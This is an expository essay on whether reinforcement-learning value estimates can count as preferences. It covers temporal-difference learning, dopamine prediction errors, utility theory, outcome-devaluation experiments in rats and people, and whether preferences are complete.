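# Can learned reward values stand in for preferences? Completeness, transitivity and stability over time

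## Reward, learned value, preference and utility

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent may be a computer program, and many neuroscientists think that animals and people learn partly in the same way. Decision theory starts with preferences. An agent ranks some options above others, and decision theorists work out which conditions a rational ranking should meet and what follows if it meets them.

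Reinforcement learning and decision theory both assign numbers to options. In reinforcement learning, the number is a learned value, the agent's estimate of the future reward that an option leads to. In decision theory, it is a utility, which represents where the option stands in the agent's ranking. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent tends to pick the option with the higher number.

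### Reward and learned value

The usual description of the setting comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Introduction* (2018). In one of their examples, a mobile robot that collects rubbish has to decide whether to search another room or return to its charger. At each time step, the robot is in some state, which is roughly the information it has about its situation (here, its position and battery level). It takes an action, such as entering the next room, then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. A designer might set the reward at 1 for each piece of rubbish collected and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and may be partly random.

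The robot's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so the next reward is a poor guide to what it should do. It needs to know how much reward lies further ahead. Most versions of the theory also weight early rewards more heavily than late ones, by means of a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1: each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The value of a state s is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards:

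V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the total. The agent does not know V(s) and has to estimate it from experience. That estimate is the learned value.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking a cup may be rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it is a necessary step towards the cup. That value depends on the policy being followed. Grinding has no value for someone who always grinds the beans but never brews them, because it leads to no coffee.

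In a machine, the designer decides what counts as reward. The source of reward is less clear in animals. Haas discusses an argument by Juechems and Summerfield that an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must itself turn them into something that works as a reward. How it does this is unsettled. The reward value of a food also varies, as Diederen and Fletcher (2020) point out in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, because hunger raises the value of even a small or bland meal.

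### Learning from errors of prediction

The simplest way to learn a value is to compare the reward expected with the reward received, then move the expectation part of the way toward the reward received. In Diederen and Fletcher's example, a person expects £10 and receives £16, so the prediction error is £6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the person moves the expectation half the way and expects £13 next time.

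This works when the outcome follows at once. When it comes later, the learner would have to wait for it and remember which earlier states to credit. Temporal-difference learning gets round the problem by using the next state's estimate as a stand-in for rewards that have not arrived yet. The rule, as Sutton and Barto give it in a later chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

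where s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has just entered, r the reward on the way, and α (alpha) the learning rate. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when things look better than they did a moment ago and negative when they look worse.

Suppose an animal hears a sound, then a short silence, then gets food, which counts as a reward of 1. Set α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and let both values start at zero. The first three trials go like this:

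| Trial | Error when the sound gives way to silence | New value of the sound | Error when food arrives | New value of the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the sound's value stays at zero because the silence that follows still has a value of zero. The food is then completely unexpected and raises the value of the silence to 0.5. On the second trial the error when the sound stops is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the sound's value rises by half of that, to 0.225. On the third the error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225, which is again 0.45. Value therefore moves backwards from the food to whatever reliably precedes it. With many more trials the value of the silence approaches 1 and that of the sound approaches 0.9, so the errors vanish and learning stops. If the food failed to arrive on the fourth trial,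 the error at that moment would be −0.875.

After three trials the sound has only half of its eventual value, although food has followed it every time. A learned value depends on the learning rate and the number of trials so far, as well as on the food that follows the sound.

The same arithmetic works for actions. The agent stores a number for each action available in a state and mostly takes the action with the highest number, with some randomness so it keeps trying the others. An agent that chooses by stored numbers alone is model-free, while a model-based agent has some representation of what its actions lead to and can calculate values from that when needed.

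Brains appear to do something similar, and the evidence is fairly direct. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. Before training, most of these neurons fired a short burst when the monkey received a drop of fruit juice. After several days in which a light came before the juice, they fired the burst at the light and no longer at the juice. When the juice failed to come, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The temporal-difference error behaves the same way. It is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for a fully predicted one and negative for an omitted one. It is also positive at the light, which arrives without warning and raises the expected reward. Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons signal this error and that the brain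 uses the signal to update its predictions. Neuroscientists call this the dopamine reward prediction error hypothesis.

The prediction-error account of dopamine has a mixed standing in 2026. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also list results that the original version cannot explain, such as dopamine responses when one reward replaces another of similar size, and a role for dopamine in learning that involves no reward. More recently, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) challenges the trial-by-trial arithmetic. In mice, learning per trial was proportional to the time between rewards, so fitting more trials into an hour did not produce more learning in that hour, contrary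 to the rule above.

On the other side, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used light to activate one type of neuron in untrained mice's striatum, a region that receives dopamine. Dopamine neurons responded with a quick rise followed by a dip, which amounts to subtracting recent input from current input. The researcher who proposed the main rival model told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the result does not totally rule his model out. The dispute is about how brains compute forecasts of reward. It is much less controversial that animals make such forecasts, since a trained animal's behaviour shows roughly how much food it expects and when.

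### Preference

A preference is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes "the agent prefers A to B" to mean that the agent considers A more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Philosophers dispute whether this consists in a judgement, a disposition to choose, or something else.

The formal theory starts from weak preference. Write A ≽ B for "the agent finds A at least as preferable as B". Two further notions follow from this one:

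- Strict preference: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent prefers A.
- Indifference: A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. The agent finds them equally good.

In the remaining case, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. The agent then has no ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equally.

Three conditions on preferences matter most for the comparison with learned values:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. A diner can rank soup against salad, or honestly doesn't mind which arrives.
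- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice.
- Temporal stability: the ranking of the same options, under the same description, does not change as time passes. A traveller who on Monday prefers a window seat for Friday's flight still prefers it on Friday.

Each of these can be questioned as a requirement of rationality. The Encyclopedia's example against completeness compares two more people in the world becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many thoughtful people would have no ranking of these outcomes.

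### From preferences to a utility function

A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preference relation ≽ is complete and transitive.

A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness is needed because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the agent has no ranking between literacy and long life, any numbers assigned to them will misrepresent it as preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity is needed because an agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) larger than itself.

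For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient for a utility function to exist. Let u(A) be the number of options, including A, that the agent finds no better than A. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every option no better than B is also no better than A, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≽ B fails, then B ≽ A by completeness, so u(B) counts every option that u(A) counts. It also counts B itself, which u(A) does not, so u(B) > u(A). For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, u is 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice.

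The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would do just as well, because only the order carries information. A utility function that records only order is called ordinal, and it cannot rank gambles. Suppose one coin flip is between options with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. If 5 is the highest utility in the set, raising it to 10 keeps the options in the same order, but the second flip then averages 5 and looks better.

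John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this in the 1940s by including gambles among the options. The Encyclopedia explains the method with three holiday destinations. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok lies between the other two, someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the chances until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

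For this to work in general, preferences over gambles must meet two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that whenever B ranks between A and C, some gamble with A and C as its outcomes is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, mixing the same chance of some third thing C into both does not reverse the ranking. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences over gambles meet all four conditions exactly when the agent ranks gambles by the average (expected) value of some utility function on the outcomes. The function is now fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

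Independence is the condition people are best known for violating. In one example, a ticket is drawn from 100. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options are changed to pay nothing, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500. Many of the same people then switch to the $2,500. Under independence, the change should make no difference because it is the same for both options, so no utility function has expected values that fit both choices.

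### Two kinds of number

A learned value has the same mathematical form as an expected utility because both are averages over possible outcomes, of reward in one case and utility in the other. But a reinforcement learner builds values from the rewards it is given and then uses them to choose, whereas a decision theorist starts with the agent's preferences and works back to utilities that fit them.

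Adding 2 to every utility doesn't change the preferences they represent, because the zero point is arbitrary, but adding 2 to every reward can change what an agent learns to do. A robot that loses 1 for each step it spends in a maze learns to hurry out, but it learns to stay if it gains 1 per step instead. A learned value can also be wrong about future reward, whereas a utility function can be wrong only by failing to match the agent's preferences. In the example above, the sound had a value of zero after one trial, even though food followed it.

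A learned value is a forecast of reward, whereas a utility is a summary of preferences. Giving each option a single number ranks the options completely and transitively, so any set of learned values is a utility function for some possible set of preferences. This does not show that the agent that did the learning has those preferences, or that they would have been the same if it had learned somewhere else or a week later. The question is under what conditions a learned value can serve as a utility.

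## What would make a learned value a preference

Whether a learned value is a preference depends partly on what a preference is. Philosophers give at least three answers, which lead to different conclusions even about simple agents.

### Three accounts of preference

On the dispositional account, to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A when both are available. The account requires nothing inside the agent beyond whatever produces those choices.

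On the judgement account, to prefer A to B is to judge that A is better, or more worth choosing. People usually choose what they judge better, but not always. A smoker may judge it better not to smoke, and then light a cigarette anyway. She prefers to smoke on the dispositional account, whereas on the judgement account she prefers not to and acts against her preference.

The reward account of desire comes from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. To want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking of it feeds into the signal that drives reward learning. A father wants his daughter to be happy if signs of her happiness push that signal up. The desire is this link to learning, and his pleasure at her happiness and his efforts on her behalf are its normal effects. The theory extends easily to preference,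 since one thing can contribute more to the signal than another. But it ties preference to reward, not to learned value. Grinding coffee beans has a learned value for a coffee drinker, but on this account hardly anyone wants to do it for its own sake.

### A table, a habit and a plan

The simplest reinforcement learner is a bandit learner, which faces the same few levers every time and stores one number for each. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and lever B does so on 40%. After many pulls, the stored numbers are about 0.7 and 0.4, and the learner nearly always pulls A. That is enough for a preference on the dispositional account. It's hard to find a judgement, because the learner stores only two numbers and no information about what the levers deliver. The learner also seems to have no preference on the reward account, because the reward arrives as a bare number and the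 learner represents nothing that the number is a reward for.

A rat may press a lever for food so often that the sight of the lever comes to trigger the press. The rat is then disposed to press, so on the dispositional account it prefers pressing to not pressing, even though it makes no judgement about food when it presses. On the reward account, whether the rat wants the food depends on whether food still acts as a reward for it, not on whether it presses.

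A planner, a model-based agent that compares the outcomes of its actions before it chooses, comes closest to satisfying the judgement account. Butlin (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search forward through a model can also act for reasons. Acting for a reason isn't quite the same as having a preference, but the planner's reason for pressing is that pressing brings food and food is good, and a bandit learner has no comparable reason.

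If a designer sets a planner's outcome values by hand and switches learning off, the planner pursues those outcomes as intelligently as before, but on the reward account it wants none of them. This is probably the account's most serious difficulty, because a father who lost the ability to learn from reward would not obviously stop wanting his daughter to be happy.

The dispositional account, by contrast, attributes preferences too readily. A habitual rat and a planning rat may press a lever equally often, and the account then attributes the same preference to both, even though an experiment can distinguish them.

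### Devaluing the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard version in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it went:

- Train: hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
- Devalue: the experimenters let one group eat pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings these rats ate fewer pellets. In a comparison group, the pellets and the illness came at separate times.
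- Test: both groups could press the lever again, but pressing brought no pellets.

The rats with the aversion pressed less. The pellets had to be withheld during the test because otherwise a rat could have pressed, tasted one and learned from the bad taste to press less. Since pressing produced nothing in either group, the difference must have come from what the rats already knew. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), to respond this way a rat must know that pressing brings pellets, and it must be able to evaluate pellets in light of its current needs and use that evaluation in deciding whether to press.

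A table of stored values fails the test, as a simple example shows. Suppose every press delivers a pellet with a reward of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. After training, the stored value of pressing is 1. The illness then changes the reward of a pellet to −1. A planner works out that pressing now leads to a reward of −1, so doing nothing is better. But the stored value of pressing is still 1, because it changes only when the animal presses and experiences the result.

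During the test, presses earn no pellets, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the stored value of pressing falls from 1 to 0.5 after one press and to 0.25 after two. It falls the same way for rats that still like pellets, so the two groups press equally often. If presses earn pellets again, the stored value for rats that no longer like them drops from 1 to 0 after one press and to −0.5 after two.

Adams had found this pattern in a 1980 study, which Nelson (2006) summarises in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. After five days of training, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one. When pressing brought pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. So the aversion was real, but their earlier pressing had not depended on it.

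The usual explanation for the difference between rats is the amount of training. According to *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), rats respond to a change in the food's value after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex did not respond even after limited training.

Dickinson attributed habits to the steady rate at which a well-trained rat presses, rather than to the amount of training itself. At a steady rate, the rat no longer experiences what happens to its food supply when it presses less. Even brief training produced habits if the food supply depended only weakly on the rate of pressing. Nelson's experiments fit this idea. When he changed the schedule or the size of the reward after long training, the rats became sensitive to the value of the food again. Long practice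 also doesn't always produce a habit. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days, and both groups remained goal-directed on the overall measure.

A rat whose actions have become habits ends up working for pellets that it avoids eating. Its stored value can't be a preference for pellets over no pellets, because it avoids the pellets themselves. The rat has stored a value for pressing in that box, based on what pressing used to bring. The three accounts agree on this, because the rat is disposed to avoid the food, any evaluation it makes of the food is unfavourable, and the food no longer acts as a reward.

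On the dispositional account, the rat still prefers pressing to not pressing, but this is a preference between movements. We can't infer from it what the rat would do if, say, pulling a chain brought the same pellets.

Goal-directed rats also use stored values, but of outcomes instead of actions. In earlier work that Balleine and colleagues review, thirsty rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar solution pressed less for it only after they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. In the 2005 experiments, rats had to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get the solution. One bout of illness reduced the second action but not the first, as if the same drink had two values. The first action decreased only after the rats tasted the solution again.

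An animal can also pass some versions of the devaluation test without planning. In the *Reward Bases* model, total reward is a weighted sum, m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …, where each r is one type of reward, such as food or water, and each m is the current strength of the matching drive. The learner stores a separate value for each type. When the animal is full, the weight on food drops, and the value of everything that leads to food immediately drops with it. Feeding a rat until it is full is a common way to devalue food, so these separate stored values might explain a later drop in pressing without any planning. An aversion to one particular kind of pellet is harder for such a model to handle, since that pellet would need its own stored value.

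Another possibility is that habits involve no stored value. In the older theory of habit, reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and a response, and some neuroscientists still think that brains mostly learn what to do without first learning what it is worth. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that algorithms of this kind don't use values to act but still need them to learn. The dispute matters little for the rat's pressing, because neither side explains it by how much the rat values pellets now.

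### Looking for habits in people

Researchers have found the rat result surprisingly hard to repeat in people. In the one early success, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, 31 people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they were full of it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra training and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students avoided mild shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that no longer served a purpose.

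Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of training either. But most of their participants, in both training groups, hardly cut back on pressing for the snack they had just filled up on. The teams concluded that one day was enough to create a habit, so further training could add nothing.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and may have planned to have it later. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth money, and after training told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly cut back on the item that had lost its value. That included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training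 and 31 of the 55 with one day, so if anything longer training made people more flexible.

The people who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued item as less unpleasant. The correlation was 0.32, and in the data from the two earlier teams it was 0.20 and 0.28. Some of the apparent habits were therefore probably ordinary preferences for an item the experimenters believed they had made worthless, though correlations this small leave most of the variation unexplained.

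People do seem to have habits in this sense. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants fell back on an old response when they had to react very fast, but chose correctly when they had more time. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, and suggests that habits might take weeks or months of practice to form. For now, persistence alone is weak evidence about anyone's preferences. A person who keeps choosing something may want it or may be acting on an old value, and we need independent evidence of what they think of the outcome to tell which.

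### Why an ordered table proves little

Checking whether an agent's learned values are coherent can't replace the experiments, because any single list of numbers passes, even one made by rolling a die for each option. An untrained network with random weights also passes, and so does the rat's outdated value for pressing.

Coherence becomes a real test only when the same options come up more than once, in conditions that could give them different numbers. Suppose an agent has learned separately in two rooms how to get juice and water:

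| | Value of the action that brings juice | Value of the action that brings water |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Room 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The values in each row are in order, but the agent takes juice in one room and water in the other, so no single ranking of the two drinks fits its choices. Perhaps it has tried the juice in room 2 only a few times and was unlucky. The same kind of check applies to menus and times. We can test whether juice still ranks above water when lemonade is also available, and whether it still does on Friday if nothing about the drinks has changed since Monday.

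Discounting can make two learned values differ just because one outcome takes longer to arrive, so a fair comparison has to keep the delay the same.

Anyone who treats learned values as preferences also has to fix in advance what counts as the same option. Someone could defend the agent by saying that juice in room 1 and juice in room 2 are different things, which gives four options and a perfect ranking again. Splitting options this way is sometimes reasonable, as when a person wants ice cream in July but not in January. But if every discrepancy justifies a new description, nothing an agent does could count as incoherent.

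### What reward and value might be in people

An agent whose learned values passed all these tests would at least act as though those values were its preferences. A further question for people is what in a person corresponds to reward and learned value.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin distinguishes several ways in which people treat things as valuable. They make choices and have dispositions to choose. They also hold evaluative attitudes, such as desires, beliefs about what is good, and preferences in the sense of comparative judgements. Reinforcement learning theory posits values of actions and outcomes, which are subpersonal, meaning they belong to processes inside the person and not to the person as a whole. Finally, people have reward functions, which Butlin describes as innate dispositions to treat certain things as rewarding for the purposes of learning. Food and some kinds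 of social contact are rewarding from the start, while people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends.

On Butlin's scheme, a person can have a learned value and a preference that conflict, as the smoker may. The strongest objection, which Butlin raises himself, is that people may have no reward functions at all. Many psychologists think people have several systems for learning values, and if these systems use different reward functions, no single function is the person's own.

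Haas gives evaluation a more central place, arguing that the mind, at a fundamental level, represents things as better or worse as well as representing how they are. She considers a stronger thesis, that evaluation is prior to perception, thought and movement, but doesn't think the evidence supports it yet. Part of her case is that reward seems to influence so much, including where people look and what they notice. This breadth makes it hard to infer preferences from such valuations, because a valuation that draws someone's eyes to the left side of a screen is not one the person would recognise as a preference for the left.

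The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada defends valuationism, which de Font-Reaulx (2026) summarises in *Evidentialism about Reward* as the view that minds contain simple representations of expected value that require no concepts and steer behaviour. Critics object that some routes to action bypass value altogether, in which case learned values explain only part of what people choose. Sripada (2026) replies in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* by distinguishing values that operate when a person decides from values that operate when a person learns. Value could therefore have shaped an action in the past without controlling it now. Whether the brain puts everything on one scale is a separate question.

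According to Haas, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield propose that people set themselves goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that reward is a by-product of measuring the distance to them. The proposal is modelled on how the body regulates itself. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it restores the body's internal balance, so water is rewarding to a thirsty animal. If Juechems and Summerfield are right, learned values are closer to preferences than they first appear, because they would be forecasts of progress towards things the person wants.

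De Font-Reaulx objects that the proposal leads to a regress. People acquire new goals, presumably by learning, but learning requires a target, which goals were supposed to supply. Sripada argues more generally, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, that the reward function sets the standard of success for learning, so the same learning can't produce it. Adding a higher-order reward function that selects among goals only moves the fixed starting point up a level.

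Sripada does allow that people come to care about new things. In one of his examples, a child is born disposed to enjoy his father's company and displays of athletic skill, and through these he becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The team then becomes rewarding in itself. This seems a plausible way for a goal to develop without a regress, but it requires an innate basis that the person never chose or learned.

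The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that reward and learned value leave out some of what people value, which lies in how they divide up the possibilities before comparing them. Her example is a woman who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist, but still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz thinks the woman is ambivalent and still holds some of her old values. If so, a table of learned values is incomplete even when every number in it is accurate, because the choice of rows and columns already reflects what the agent cares about.

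The obvious reply is that the question about lunch is a leftover habit. If the woman would drop it without regret once a friend pointed it out, it's hard to see what she still values. Aronowitz's evidence is that people's ways of dividing up events depend on language, culture and personal history as well as on current rewards. This supports the claim that the divisions carry information about a person's past more than the claim that the person still cares. Some divisions may also follow from current goals, since *Goals and the Structure of Experience* models goals and representations as shaping each other.

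### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own view begins with two roles that reward has in the standard theory, which seem to conflict in people. Reward is the signal that updates learned values, so in animals it should be something simple and innate, like the response to sugar. It is also what the agent is ultimately trying to get. But if people are ultimately trying to get the innate signal, then science and love are only means of producing more of it, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that stimulates it directly.

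His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value and which the agent is trying to get. He compares this with vision, where the brain uses light on the retina to represent an object's distance, not the light itself. In the same way, a learned value is an estimate of future basic value, which the mind forms from reward signals. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* treats pleasure in a related way, as a quick first estimate of long-run value that later information can correct.

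A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The agent never observes θ, but after each step it receives an observation o whose probability depends on s, a, s′ and θ. An ideal agent would assign a probability to each possible θ, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and value a state by averaging over the possibilities. Its estimates would approach the truth as long as its model was correct and the evidence was not systematically misleading.

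Brains probably don't carry out this calculation, and de Font-Reaulx argues that they don't need to. They can use the temporal-difference rule with the observation o in place of the reward r. For a learner that keeps a separate entry for each state, the estimates still converge on the true values if the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

Noise is harmless under this condition because it averages out. If a meal has a basic value of 0.6 and produces signals of 0.2 and 1.0 equally often, the estimate settles at 0.6 as the learning rate shrinks. A consistent bias doesn't average out, as in de Font-Reaulx's example, where basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 but an average signal of 0.9, and a salad has 0.6 for both, the learner ends up ranking the doughnut first, and eating more doughnuts won't correct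 the mistake.

Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without taking a bite. De Font-Reaulx explains this as inference directly revising the estimate of the doughnut's value. He explains the refusal to press the pleasure button in a similar way, since a signal a person has manufactured is misleading evidence about basic value.

If evidentialism is correct, learned values look much more like preferences on the judgement account, because they are estimates of how good things are and can be mistaken. On this view, the habitual rat's estimate for pressing is outdated because it does not reflect new evidence about the food. But the view makes it harder to say which values are mistaken. Sugar might be what matters for one agent, whose signals are accurate, and health for another, whose signals are biased towards sugar. Both could receive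 exactly the same signals all their lives, so nothing in their experience of reward would show which of them was in error.

De Font-Reaulx answers a related objection, that evidentialism requires values to exist objectively in the world. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity the mind represents and uses to govern motivation. In his example, a man called Kurt pursues holiness, and psychologists could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a separate question. But the doughnut case depends on that question, because without some standard of accuracy there is no basis for calling the doughnut's high value a mistake rather than the agent's preference.

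Sripada's argument about fixed starting points also applies here, although less directly. In evidentialism, learning changes only the agent's estimates of basic value, so the agent doesn't have to learn its standard of success. But it still needs an initial assumption about how signals relate to basic value, such as that sweetness is usually a good sign. It can't get that assumption from the signals alone, because it needs the assumption to interpret them.

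## Completeness: whether every pair of options can be compared

A reinforcement learner can compare any two options it has learned values for, because the values are numbers. People sometimes seem to have no ranking of two options. Completeness requires that they either prefer one option or be indifferent between the two, so a test of completeness must distinguish indifference from having no ranking.

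### The small-improvement test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the usual example, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist, and neither seems better to her. If the legal career paid £500 a year more, she would prefer it to the original legal career, so if she had been indifferent between law and music, she should now prefer law. But the extra £500 probably doesn't settle the choice for her, and adding it to the clarinetist's salary instead wouldn't either. In that case she was never indifferent, and the two careers are incomparable for her.

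The test assumes that her preferences are transitive. Write L for law, L⁺ for law with the raise and M for music. If she is indifferent between law and music, then L ≽ M and M ≽ L. Since L⁺ ≽ L and L ≽ M, transitivity gives L⁺ ≽ M. If M ≽ L⁺ also held, then L ≽ M and M ≽ L⁺ would give L ≽ L⁺, which contradicts her preference for the raise. So if she is indifferent, she must strictly prefer L⁺ to M.

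One career may suit her better even though she can't tell which. That would make her uncertain about the careers, but it wouldn't give her a preference between them, at least on the judgement account.

To see how the difference would appear in choice data, suppose a researcher could ask her each question 100 times, with no memory of her earlier answers, and she had to answer every time. The results might look like this:

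| | If she is indifferent | If the careers are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses law over music | 50 | 50 |
| Chooses better-paid law over law | 95 | 95 |
| Chooses better-paid law over music | 95 | about 50 |

Asking someone only to choose between a career in law and one in music would not show whether she is indifferent or unable to compare them, because she has to pick one either way. A researcher who uses her answers to fit a number to each career will give both the same number and conclude that she is indifferent. The same problem arises when researchers make a language model pick one of two outcomes.

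A researcher can draw the wrong conclusion even after asking the full set of questions. Comparing two unlike careers may be noisier than comparing two salaries, so the raise might move her choices only from 50% to 52%, and the researcher would miss it. The researcher would need about 2,500 answers to bring the standard error down to one percentage point. Letting her pay a little to postpone the decision helps somewhat, since an indifferent person has no reason to pay. But someone who expects to learn more about the careers might also pay.

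### Numbers with no comparison behind them

An agent that chooses strictly by learned values never shows incomparability on this test, because if two values are equal, the slightest increase in one settles the choice. But those values may contain no information about how the options compare.

The simplest case is an option the agent has never tried, which still has the initial value the designer chose. Suppose lever A has given an average reward of 0.6 and the agent has never pulled lever C. If untried levers start at 0, A ranks above C, and an agent that always pulls the lever with the highest value will never find out whether C gives 0.3 or 0.9. If they start at 2, C ranks above A. If C gives 0.3 on each pull and the learning rate is 0.5, C's value falls from 2 to 1.15, 0.725 and 0.5125 over three pulls, and the agent then goes back to A.

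Designers sometimes choose an optimistic start like this because it makes the agent try everything. But before the first pull, the agent's apparent preference between A and C is only a setting in its program. Starting at zero isn't neutral either, because zero is optimistic when all rewards are negative.

An agent that stores a range for each lever instead of a single number can leave some pairs unranked. Suppose it puts A between 0.5 and 0.7 and C between 0 and 1, and ranks two levers only when their ranges don't overlap. It then has no ranking of A and C. Adding 0.05 to C's payoff moves C's range to 0.05 to 1.05, which still overlaps with A's, so the agent still can't rank them. Its preferences are incomplete in the exact sense, though it can learn enough to rank the two by pulling C a few dozen times. It's less clear that more information would settle the choice between law and music.

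Options that the agent learned about separately may lack a common scale, depending on what the agent stores. An agent that records the average number of drops of juice from each action can compare actions from any two rooms. But some algorithms store only tendencies to act, and strengthen a tendency when the outcome is better than expected. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) give an example in which four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. After training, the tendencies may be 0, 0, 1 and 0, because the algorithm has settled on one of the two best actions.

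Suppose the same agent learns in a second room, where two actions yield 10 and 20 drops, and ends up with tendencies of 0 and 1. If we read the tendencies as values, 3 drops in the first room outrank 10 in the second. The agent also has no basis for choosing between 1 drop and 2 if the better actions disappear. People make somewhat similar mistakes when they learn an option's value relative to its alternatives.

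Even when an animal knows both options well, two reasonable measures of value can disagree. In a breakpoint procedure, each reward requires more lever presses than the last, for example one, then two, then four, until the animal gives up. In a choice procedure, the animal picks one of two rewards. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) describes a finding by Serge Ahmed that rats would work harder for a drug than for saccharin, a sweetener, but took the saccharin when they could have either.

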